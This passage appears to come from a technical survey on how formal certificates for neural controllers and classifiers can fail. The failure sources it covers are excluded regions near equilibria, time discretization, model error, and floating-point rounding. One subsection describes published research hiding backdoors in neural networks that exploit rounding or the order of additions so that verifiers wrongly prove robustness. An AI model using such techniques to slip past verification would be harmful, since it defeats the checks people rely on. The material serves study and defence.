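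A standard textbook test would show that the equilibrium in this example is unstable. If A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable when all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, and unstable when any has a positive real part. Here A is the single number 0.01. The test takes little computation, but it doesn't determine how far stability extends, so it cannot by itself replace the missing check inside the ball.

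### Separate proofs for the inner region

In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023), Liu, Meng and colleagues pointed out that the SMT checks of Chang, Roohi and Gao, and of a later extension to unknown dynamics, leave out a region around the origin. To close this gap, the longer version of their work, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, gives conditions that SMT solvers can check both near the equilibrium and far from it. The check near the equilibrium uses a quadratic Lyapunov function derived from the linearized system.

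The idea is to replace the inequality V′ < 0, whose margin vanishes, with one whose margin does not. Suppose the eigenvalues of A all have negative real parts. The equation AᵀP + PA = −I then has a solution P for which V = xᵀPx is positive away from the equilibrium, and along the linear system x′ = Ax its rate V′ is exactly −|x|². Now let s be the largest amount by which the partial derivatives of f differ from A anywhere in the ball. By the mean value theorem, f(x) differs from Ax by at most s|x|, so

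V′ ≤ −(1 − 2‖P‖s)|x|².

The solver only has to prove that 2‖P‖s is below 1. Near the equilibrium, s is almost 0, so the inequality holds by a wide margin and the tolerance δ does no harm.

For x′ = −x + x³, the linearization at the origin is A = −1, and the Lyapunov equation gives P = 1/2. The derivative of the right-hand side differs from A by 3x², so the condition becomes 3x² < 1, which holds for |x| up to 0.57. For x′ = 0.01x − x³, which is unstable at the origin, the Lyapunov equation gives P = −50, so V is negative away from the origin and the method rejects the system.

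If the inner and outer proofs use different functions, the excluded ball must lie inside the region of attraction that the inner proof establishes, because a trajectory can leave the ball even while the inner function decreases.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos avoid the problem of joining two functions by using one throughout. Their V is the squared change in a network's output from its value at the equilibrium, plus a quadratic term. They choose the quadratic term so that, close to the equilibrium, V′ equals −α|x|² plus a remainder that shrinks faster than |x|². From bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics and on the network's weights, they calculate a radius within which the remainder is too small to make V′ positive. dReal checks only the states outside a small ball around the equilibrium, whose radius they set to 10⁻⁴ in their experiments. The proof is valid if that ball is no larger than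 the calculated radius and the derivative bounds are proven, not estimated from samples.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) applies the same principle to second derivatives. The method trains V so that V′ is close to a chosen function −ω, then must show that the error is small relative to ω, which vanishes at the equilibrium. Inside a ball around the equilibrium, it is enough to bound the second derivatives of the error by a positive constant, which, unlike ω, does not vanish there. For an inverted pendulum, Liu used a ball of radius 0.1 and the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN. A smaller ball made the check outside it harder, and a larger ball made the check inside it harder. With 400 hidden units, verification took about two minutes and certified that the error was at most 0.0033% of ω.

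These methods need a linear part that dominates near the equilibrium. The system x′ = −x³ has no such part. Its A is 0, so the textbook test gives no answer, although the origin is stable. Liu's paper on anchored networks covers such cases by comparing the system with its leading homogeneous part, which scales by r^d when the state scales by r. In this example, d = 3. With V = x², the ratio V′/V = −2x² tends to 0 at the origin, but dividing it by |x|^(d−1) = x² gives −2. In general, this normalized rate approaches a value that depends only on direction as the state nears the equilibrium. If the leading part alone gives a normalized rate of at most −η in every direction, and the higher-order terms and the network together change it by less than η within a radius ρ, then V decreases throughout that ball.

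Liu multiplies a verified local Lyapunov function by the exponential of a network whose output is 0 at the equilibrium. The product is positive away from the equilibrium for any weights and decreases in some neighbourhood of it. A solver must still check the normalized rate outside the ball and show that the chosen level set does not touch the edge of the domain.

Liu verified two systems with two state variables in this way. One has a cubic leading part that admits no polynomial Lyapunov function, and verifying it took dReal 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN 53 seconds. The other models two electrical machines and took dReal 1,045 seconds and α,β-CROWN 20 seconds. Liu could not verify the ten-dimensional system this way and reported only the sampled test for it.

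## Certificates proved for a model that differs from the deployed system

Even when a proof covers every state, including those next to the equilibrium, the deployed system may differ from the equations given to the verifier. It may pass through states between time steps that the model leaves out, obey different physics, or have a controller that reacts more slowly than the model assumes.

### Motion between time steps

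Many learned certificates use discrete-time models, which give the next state F(x) as a function of the current state x. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the usual barrier conditions on initial and unsafe states but replace the condition on B′ with B(F(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

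These conditions imply that the system is never in an unsafe state at a time step. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) therefore defines discrete-time safety by the states at the steps and treats safety between them as a separate question.

A point starts at (1, 0) and circles the origin at constant speed, with x₁′ = −ωx₂ and x₂′ = ωx₁. The only unsafe state is (−1, 0). If the model's time step is 2π/ω, the time of one full turn, every state returns to itself and F(x) = x. The function B = −x₁ then passes every check. It is −1 at the initial state and 1 at the unsafe state, and with λ = 1 the condition on each step becomes B(x) ≤ B(x). But the real point reaches (−1, 0) after half a turn, between two time steps of the model.

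This B fails the continuous-time condition of Edwards and colleagues because, at (0, 1), B is 0 and B′ = ωx₂ = ω, which is positive.

Shorter steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. With 100 steps per turn, the point still moves 0.063 between steps, so a smaller unsafe region can lie between two visited states. If the state never moves faster than M and a step lasts τ, every state on the trajectory lies within Mτ/2 of a visited one. Enlarging the unsafe set by Mτ/2 in all directions before the check therefore accounts for the states between steps. This margin is 0.031 for 100 steps per turn. For one step per turn it is π, which is more than the circle's diameter, so the enlarged unsafe set contains the initial state and no barrier function exists.

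### The discretization gap

*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) derives a margin for barrier functions learned from recorded trajectories. The certificate covers a limited time T and lets B rise, but too slowly for a trajectory to get from the initial set to the unsafe set in that time. If b₀ is the highest value of B on the initial set and b₁ the lowest on the unsafe set, B′ must stay below (b₁ − b₀)/T. Recorded states give only the average rate of change of B between consecutive samples. In the rotation example, with T equal to one turn and one sample per turn, the average rate is 0 and the limit is 2/T, so the averages satisfy the condition.

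The discretization gap is the amount by which the true rate can exceed the average. The rate is B′ = ∇B·f. Suppose f and ∇B have norms of at most M_f and M_B and Lipschitz constants L_f and L_B. Then B′ has Lipschitz constant M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B, and the state moves at most M_f·τ between samples that are τ apart. The gap is therefore at most

d = τ·M_f·(M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B).

If the averages stay more than d below the limit, the true rate also stays below the limit. For the rotation on the unit disc, M_f and L_f are both ω, M_B is 1 and L_B is 0, so d = ω²τ = 2πω. The limit 2/T is about 0.32ω, so B fails the tightened check.

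The theorem covers the time between samples, but not unrecorded starting states. For those, Rickard and colleagues bound the probability that the certificate's conditions fail on a new trajectory. On a model of a jet engine, 1,000 trajectories and about six minutes of computation gave a bound of 1.5% with 99% confidence. An earlier method needed 257,149 samples and 85 minutes, but its certificate covers all trajectories at the same confidence. On a system with four state variables, 100 trajectories gave a bound of 21%, which is too weak to certify anything safety-critical, whereas the earlier method would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples. Rickard and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants in their experiments, so d is only an estimate there.

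### Controllers that act at intervals, late or within limits

A digital controller measures the state, computes an input and holds it until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the usual continuous-time condition on control barrier functions assumes that the controller computes and applies its input continuously.

A controller sets the velocity u of a robot at distance x from a wall, so x′ = u. With u = −5x applied continuously, the robot slows as it approaches. The function h = x satisfies h′ ≥ −5h with equality, which proves that the robot never touches the wall. If the controller instead updates u every 0.3 seconds and holds it constant in between, a robot starting at x = 1 moves at u = −5 until the next update, when it is 0.5 beyond the wall. Any update interval longer than 0.2 seconds causes a collision. With 0.1-second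 updates, the distance halves each time and the robot stays safe.

A delay can do more damage than an update interval of the same length. If the robot starts from rest at x = 1 and the controller always acts on a measurement 0.1 seconds old, the robot hits the wall within 0.3 seconds. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another small example of control that is safe in continuous time but violates the constraint when applied in steps.

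The remedy is to add a margin to the continuous condition at each update, so that the condition still holds until the next one. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) discusses the margin (l₁Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1), where T is the update interval, Δ bounds the speed of the system, and l₁ and l₂ are Lipschitz constants. This margin is roughly l₁ΔT for short intervals but grows exponentially for long ones. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares h at successive updates and adds a margin large enough to guarantee safety at all times. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee. If the error from holding the input is small enough, the state stays in a slightly enlarged safe set, so small violations remain possible.

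Actuators also have limits. A quadrotor must tilt before it can brake horizontally, and its turning rate is limited. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) warns that a barrier based on the current state alone permits the fast approaches in which the time needed to tilt matters most. Suppose a drone flies at 4 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It stops within 1 metre once it is braking, but if it first needs 0.3 seconds to tilt and does not slow down meanwhile, it covers another 1.2 metres. A barrier that counts only the braking distance would accept this speed 1.5 metres from a wall, although the drone needs 2.2 metres to stop.

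### How much model error a certificate tolerates

Suppose a model predicts that the next state is F̂(x), the real next state is F(x), and the two never differ by more than e. If V falls by at least a in every step of the model and has Lipschitz constant L, then

V(F(x)) ≤ V(F̂(x)) + L·e ≤ V(x) − a + L·e.

If V has Lipschitz constant L, the model's next-state error is at most e, and V provably falls by at least a per step on the model, then V is guaranteed to fall on the real system only if L·e < a. With L = 2 and a = 0.01, an error of 0.004 still leaves a decrease of at least 0.002 per step, but an error of 0.006 could let V rise by 0.002. The same rule holds in continuous time, where an error of e in x′ changes V′ by at most L·e.

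A certificate's decrease condition usually fails on the real system close to an equilibrium, because the decrease proved for the model shrinks to zero there and the model error often doesn't. Let the model be x′ = −x with V = x², and let the real system be x′ = −x + 0.1, where the 0.1 is a small constant force that the model omits. On the real system V′ = −2x² + 0.2x, which is positive for x between 0 and 0.1, and the state settles at 0.1 instead of 0. A proof that the model converges to the equilibrium therefore establishes only that the real system converges to a neighbourhood of it.

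The error bound must also hold at every state in the region, so a learned model's average error on test data cannot replace e. For numerical approximations of known equations, the bound can be derived mathematically. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses the fact that the error per step shrinks with the update interval. Once the Lipschitz constant times the error is no larger than the margin, the real system stays in a slightly enlarged safe set.

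For a physical machine, the model's error has to be measured. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) estimates how far the hardware departs from its simulator, adds disturbances of that size to the simulator and tests controllers there. This gives a statistical guarantee about random runs in that simulator. Controllers chosen this way succeeded in all the reported hardware demonstrations, which used small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot.

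### LSNC-ReLU: a neural network in place of a quadrotor's equations

The 2024 edition of the annual neural network verification competition included LSNC, a benchmark in which the model is an approximation. Its problems concern the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the benchmark's files contained nonlinear operations that model the quadrotor's dynamics. The system has six state variables and two rotor thrusts (*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, 2025), and its equations include the sine and cosine of the pitch angle.

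In the 2025 edition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, LSNC-ReLU used a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this was done so the problem would contain only ReLU units and no trigonometric functions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and many verifiers handle ReLU units best. The verifier has to prove the stability conditions for states in random rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

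A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the imitation. The benchmark's description gives no bound on the imitation's error relative to the real equations, so nobody can check whether L·e < a. A ReLU network is piecewise linear and cannot reproduce a sine exactly. If it followed sin θ between −π/2 and π/2 with eight straight pieces of equal width that meet on the curve, the error would reach 0.019. With the thrust roughly equal to the drone's weight, that error would change the horizontal acceleration by nearly 0.2 m/s².

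None of this matters for comparing verifiers, which is the benchmark's purpose, but it would matter if someone cited a "holds" verdict as evidence about a quadrotor. Outside the competition, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) also uses a neural network to approximate the dynamics of the system whose controller it certifies.

### Verified controllers that crashed

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, ran verified controllers on the hardware they were meant for, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The controllers were neural networks that steered the car through a hallway using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The team trained 12 networks with 21 beams each, using the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. For seven of the networks, a verifier proved that the modelled car stays more than 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from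 any start in a 20-centimetre range. For the other five, the verifier ran out of time or crashed. The method computes the set of reachable states and uses no certificate function, but its proof depends on the model just as a certificate proof does.

Each network then drove the real car ten times in the hallway as it was, and ten times with most reflective surfaces covered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall:

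| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, trained with DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, trained with TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Not verified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The sensor reports open space where a surface reflects its beam away, and the model did not include this fault. The proofs were correct for the model, yet two verified controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs in the ordinary hallway. With the reflective surfaces covered, unverified networks did as well as verified ones. There was a hint of the problem during verification, when the starting range had to be split into smaller pieces for the two DDPG networks than for the TD3 networks. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five beams near the corner in simulation, one of the two DDPG networks stayed safe in only 24% of runs. They could not train a network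 that withstood such faults.

A simulator can also differ from the model used in a proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) used a theorem prover to show that a car obeying certain rules never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. In the simulator that came with the case study, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed. If a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 braked, its target dropped to 15, so it still accelerated. A proof about the written specification would not have applied to the networks supplied with the simulator, so Prebet and colleagues trained new ones whose actions set the acceleration directly.

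Verification then exposed faults that testing had missed. One network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs against a car that braked hard. The verifier found 11,059 input regions where the network acted unsafely, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

In 221 of these cases the simulated car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof rules out. The error was in the simulator, which used Euler's method and so treated speed as constant during each short time step. The spurious crashes disappeared with finer steps. If each step uses the speed at its start, a car braking from 20 m/s travels 1 metre too far with ten steps per second and 0.1 metres too far with 100. A crash in simulation is therefore not by itself a counterexample to a certificate.

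### Monitors that check conditions at run time

A run-time monitor checks the conditions at the states that occur while the system operates. Prebet and colleagues turned their proof into such a check on the controller's actions. Without it, the first network they trained crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard. There were no crashes with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions by braking, or with a shield that picked the network's highest-rated safe action. However, the simulator departed from the model so often that a full test of whether the environment matched the model would have switched the shield off in most states. The team therefore tested only whether the state satisfied the proof's invariant.

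Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor the barrier conditions directly, without a model of the dynamics. They estimate B′ from successive observations, with an error of at most half the discretization gap d defined above. They tested this on a delivery drone among 1,024 others, using a controller and barrier function that an existing method had learned but nobody had verified. The drone was outside the unsafe set 93.99% of the time, but the condition on B′ held only 45.38% of the time.

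Yu and colleagues then retrained both networks on the states that the monitor had flagged. The share of time the drone was safe rose to 99.13%, compared with 96.61% after retraining only on states that were already unsafe. A second monitor, which predicts violations, raised the share of time the condition on B′ held to 91.67%. A valid barrier function needs 100%, so the repaired function still does not prove safety. They state that their method gives no guarantee after repair.

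Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, add a proof that covers the near future. At each observation, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time and verifies the certificate only there. If observations are ε apart and warnings must come h in advance, the region must cover the next 2ε + h. The monitor is sound if each check finishes within ε, because a new verdict is then ready before the period covered by the previous one ends.

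They tested it on a satellite approaching another, with 323 random starting states. A conventional verifier could not settle one barrier network within two hours and proved another unsafe:

| Barrier network | Conventional verifier | Runs flagged, looking 4 s ahead | Runs flagged, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | safe, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | safe, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
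| 8 layers of 16 units | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | unsafe, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

Each check took under 16 milliseconds on average, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. A flag means the certificate fails at some point in the predicted region, but the satellite may never reach that point. The prediction relies on a model of the satellite, so the monitor can fail if that model is wrong. Henzinger and colleagues add that the backup controller may act too late if the system is already near the edge of the safe set.

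### Repairing a certificate after deployment

Sometimes the dynamics stay the same but the surroundings change, as when a new, lasting obstacle makes part of a certified safe set unsafe. Lv and colleagues handle this case by keeping the old barrier function and controller everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they reuse the barrier network's earlier layers and compute new last-layer weights by linear programming. They check the barrier conditions on a grid, with margins based on the grid spacing and Lipschitz constants so that the result holds throughout the box. If no weights work, they also adjust the controller inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both the barrier function and the controller there.

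A valid certificate for each region is not enough, because a trajectory may cross between the regions. The method therefore also verifies that the barrier value does not rise above its allowed level when the state enters or leaves the box.

In tests on four systems with five new obstacles each, every repair succeeded. Retraining from scratch mostly failed within its two-hour limit, and where it succeeded, repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The controllers' average reward fell by 16.2%. On one system with three new obstacles, the repairs and 200 runs took 96 seconds in total, while a shield took 573 seconds and intervened 1,354 times. All 200 runs succeeded with the repaired certificate, compared with 97% with the shield.

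The repaired certificate still depends on the model of the dynamics and on sensors that locate the obstacle correctly. It also uses the same discrete-time conditions that B = −x₁ satisfies in the rotation example, so it guarantees safety at the time steps but not between them.

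## Rounding errors in verifiers and in the networks they verify

Most proofs about neural networks and certificates treat every quantity as a real number with unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant binary digits, and round any result that needs more. This can cause a false acceptance, either because rounding inside the verifier hides a violation or because the verifier's result is correct for the real-valued network but the rounded network that people deploy behaves differently.

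### Why the order of additions matters

The common 64-bit format stores 53 significant binary digits. It represents every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but just above that only the even ones. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ therefore has to choose between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, which are equally close, and the usual rounding rule picks 2⁵³. As a result, the order of additions changes the answer:

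- (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, because rounding removes each 1 in turn;
- (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2, the exact sum.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic to account for their own rounding errors. They compute a lower and an upper bound for each operation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the interval always contains the exact result. It may not contain the result a computer gets by adding the same numbers in a different order. For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 first makes no rounding errors, and its interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that starts from 2⁵³ gets 2⁵³, which is outside that interval. If the verifier also starts from 2⁵³, its interval runs from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and contains both results.

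Each unit of a neural network adds up many products in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library, and the order can change the rounded sum. In the 32-bit format, which many networks use, adding 1 to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, gives 2²⁴ again because the result is rounded.

### Inputs that refute a proved claim

Much of the work on neural network verifiers concerns robustness, the claim that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance ε of a given one. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves such a claim or finds a counterexample. One complete verifier, MIPVerify, turns the claim into an optimization problem and solves it with Gurobi, a commercial solver that uses 64-bit arithmetic.

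Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images that refute MIPVerify's proofs. They trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and picked 32 test images from each set that the verifier had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, so that some permitted change almost altered the label. Then they made tiny random changes to that near miss, hoping that rounding errors in the running network would tip it over. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, all available in the PyTorch library:

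| Implementation | Proofs refuted, MNIST | Proofs refuted, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| CPU, default convolution | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| GPU, standard convolution | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| GPU, Winograd convolution | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The search refuted 82 of the 320 proofs, 32 of them with the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. It succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct label led by less than 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ at the near miss, and in 18 of these the network already mislabelled the near miss. The other attempts failed mostly because the verifier ran out of time or because its arithmetic differed too much from the network's, which left the near miss too far from the boundary.

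These results concern the dimmed images, which are at the limit of what the verifier can prove, and do not show that the proofs for the original images were wrong. Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin, such as verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because nobody has bounded the solver's error, which may be much larger on some networks. They note that other researchers had already seen MIPVerify return invalid numbers on networks with some connections removed.

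CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, gave no false proofs on the dimmed images. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to settle such close cases. However, loose bounds did not prevent false proofs on a network specially built by Jia and Rinard. All five implementations of CROWN gave a false robustness proof on it. For speed, verifiers merge consecutive layers that act as a single linear function, so they perform different arithmetic from the network.

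Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited numerical errors inside the optimization solver. Their method can add a backdoor to any network and use the solver's errors to conceal it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that changes the network's answers when a trigger is present. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested one of these networks on ten verifier set-ups. Three set-ups that rely on numerical optimization missed the backdoor, five others caught it, and two produced no result.

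### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds cover every output of the real-valued network. It is practically sound if its bounds cover every output the deployed network can produce, whatever the number format, hardware and order of operations. Running the verifier in unlimited precision doesn't make it practically sound, because its bounds are still for the real-valued network.

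They prove that interval arithmetic always covers the exact result, and that it also covers the computed result if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, or varies from run to run as it often does on GPUs, some computed results can fall outside the interval. They prove this with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. More refined bound propagation methods reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum, so they have the same problem.

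Some tools widen their intervals to allow for rounding, but Szász and colleagues show that this can still fail if the verifier and the network add numbers in different orders. A computer that starts from 2⁵³ and adds nine ones, one at a time, ends at 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound above 2⁵³ even after widening. No simple rule identifies the worst order. For the numbers 2⁵³, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding from the largest down gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding from the smallest up gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

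To test real verifiers, they took a published MNIST classifier that had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and added backdoors to it. Each backdoored network contains a sum whose value depends on the computer that evaluates it. One value leaves the network's labels unchanged, and another makes them wrong. Some backdoors are triggered by 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and three others by the order of additions. The sums in those three range from one that interval arithmetic handles easily to one that it gets wrong in nearly every order. The networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active.

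Szász and colleagues ran the three order-dependent networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then asked each of the ten verifier set-ups to prove robustness for 100 images. A set-up caught a backdoor if it proved none of them robust:

| Backdoor reacts to | Environments that activated it | Set-ups that caught it |
|---|---|---|
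| precision | whichever precision it targeted | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, easy case | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder case | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The ten set-ups covered eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN. Only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono caught the harder case. These four have no theoretical guarantee, so Szász and colleagues attribute the result to wider intervals or a fortunate order of operations. In the easy case, one library on a CPU classified 98.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 0.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

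The hardest case provides the weakest evidence, because none of the eight environments activated the backdoor. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order of operations a complex environment might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The precision result doesn't depend on this argument, because verifying that network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploying it in 32-bit arithmetic produces a proof of robustness and a deployed classifier that is almost always wrong.

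A verifier that accepts looser bounds can cover every order of addition without finding the worst one. By a standard result in numerical analysis, when a computer rounds to the nearest number, its sum of n numbers differs from the exact sum by at most (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, in any order. Here u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit and 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. For 2⁵³, 1 and 1, this error bound is slightly more than 2, just enough to include a computed sum of 2⁵³. The backdoors above depend on huge numbers that cancel each other, and such numbers make the error bound large.

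On ordinary networks, the size of the rounding allowance depends on the precision. If a unit adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100, the allowance is about 10⁻¹¹ in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic. Over many layers, the 32-bit allowances could prevent a verifier from proving true claims. The bound also doesn't cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which compute different sums.

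### Sums of squares from numerical solvers

Rounding has also produced false certificates when nobody was trying to fool a verifier. For systems described by polynomials, the conditions on an invariant, a Lyapunov function or a barrier function often require some polynomial p never to be negative. One way to prove this is to write p as a sum of squares. For example,

2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)²,

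and the right-hand side cannot be negative. Finding the squares amounts to finding a symmetric matrix Q such that p = zᵀQz, where z lists products of the variables such as x², y² and xy. Q must also be positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. Numerical solvers search for such matrices by semidefinite programming, and in the terms used here they are learners. If a pipeline treats the solver's answer "feasible" as the verdict, it has no verifier.

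Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, explain why a solver's answer of "feasible" does not prove that a polynomial p is a sum of squares. Most solvers start from a positive semidefinite matrix that gives the wrong polynomial and adjust it until the coefficients are close enough to those of p, typically within about 10⁻⁸. The answer therefore shows only that some polynomial near p is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 10⁻⁹ is negative when x is between −0.00003 and 0.00003, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can report it as feasible because it differs from x² by only 10⁻⁹.

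Roux (2022), in a talk with the same title, gives an example that goes wrong "without warning". A program starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeatedly replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁. A solver proposed the invariant p ≥ 0, where

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

If both variables start at 1.06066, their squares add up to 2.25, as the program allows. Three iterations later they are −1.60 and 1.60, and p is about −2.6.

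Roux also shows that a polynomial of degree six, which Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 as an inductive invariant of a small program, is not one. The proposed invariant requires the polynomial to be nonnegative. At x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = −0.9 it is about 0.81, but one iteration of the loop leads to x₁ = 3.24 and x₂ = −1.701, where it is about −7.2. The polynomial may still be nonnegative in every state that the program reaches, but the certificate does not prove it. Other invariants from the same paper passed Roux's formal check.

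Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017) report in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* that solver results are often unreliable because of rounding, badly conditioned problems and problems whose solutions leave no room for error. They also found that existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming were often inadequate for this purpose.

*Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checks each candidate invariant symbolically after solving. Of the 15 benchmark programs that its method for invariants with equations could handle, 14 yielded a valid invariant and one failed because of a numerical error of about 10⁻⁵. On two larger problems, the solver returned "infeasible" although an invariant existed. The wrong answer loses a proof, but it leads to a false acceptance only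 if someone takes it to mean that no invariant exists.

### Rounding to fractions and checking exactly

The usual repair is to round the solver's numbers to simple fractions and check the result in exact arithmetic. One of Wu and colleagues' programs finds the whole number nearest to the square root of y. It starts with x = y/2 and r = 0, and each iteration subtracts r from x and then adds 1 to r. The solver proposed an equation for y whose main terms were

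y = 1.9999999314x − 0.9999999624r + 0.9999999665r²,

along with three terms with coefficients below 10⁻⁸. This is false from the start. If y is 2,000, then x is 1,000 and the full formula gives about 1,999.996. Rounding the coefficients gives y = 2x + r² − r. This equation holds at the start, and the loop preserves it exactly, because 2(x − r) + (r + 1)² − (r + 1) simplifies to 2x + r² − r.

Rounding a numerical solution only gives a better candidate invariant, which an exact check must then prove. In *Synthesizing Basic Semialgebraic Invariants by Semidefinite Programming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2019) rounded x² − 1.9999999999993848y² − 3.959980272907701 ≤ 0 to x² − 2y² − 3.95998 ≤ 0, then used the SMT solver Z3 to confirm that the rounded inequality was an invariant. They say that solving the original problem in unlimited precision works only for small problems.

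Exact checks can be slow, because the fractions may acquire very long denominators. Sometimes no fraction works. For example, if the conditions require q ≥ 0, q² ≤ 2 and q² ≥ 2, then q must be √2, and rounding it to any fraction violates one of them. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, address such problems by building a system of polynomial equations from the approximate solution instead of rounding it. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, showed that translating polynomial inequalities into semidefinite programs generally produces problems with no room for error.

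Martin-Dorel and Roux avoid fractions in the solver's matrix Q by bounding its error. They compute δ, the largest difference between a coefficient of p and the corresponding coefficient of zᵀQz. Correcting the differences changes each entry of Q by at most δ. If Q has s rows, the correction lowers vᵀQv by at most sδ|v|² for any vector v. So if Q − sδI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix, the corrected matrix is too, and p is a sum of squares.

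For x² − 10⁻⁹, the solver's Q has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, s is 2 and δ is 10⁻⁹. Subtracting sδ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ makes the first entry negative, so the method gives no proof.

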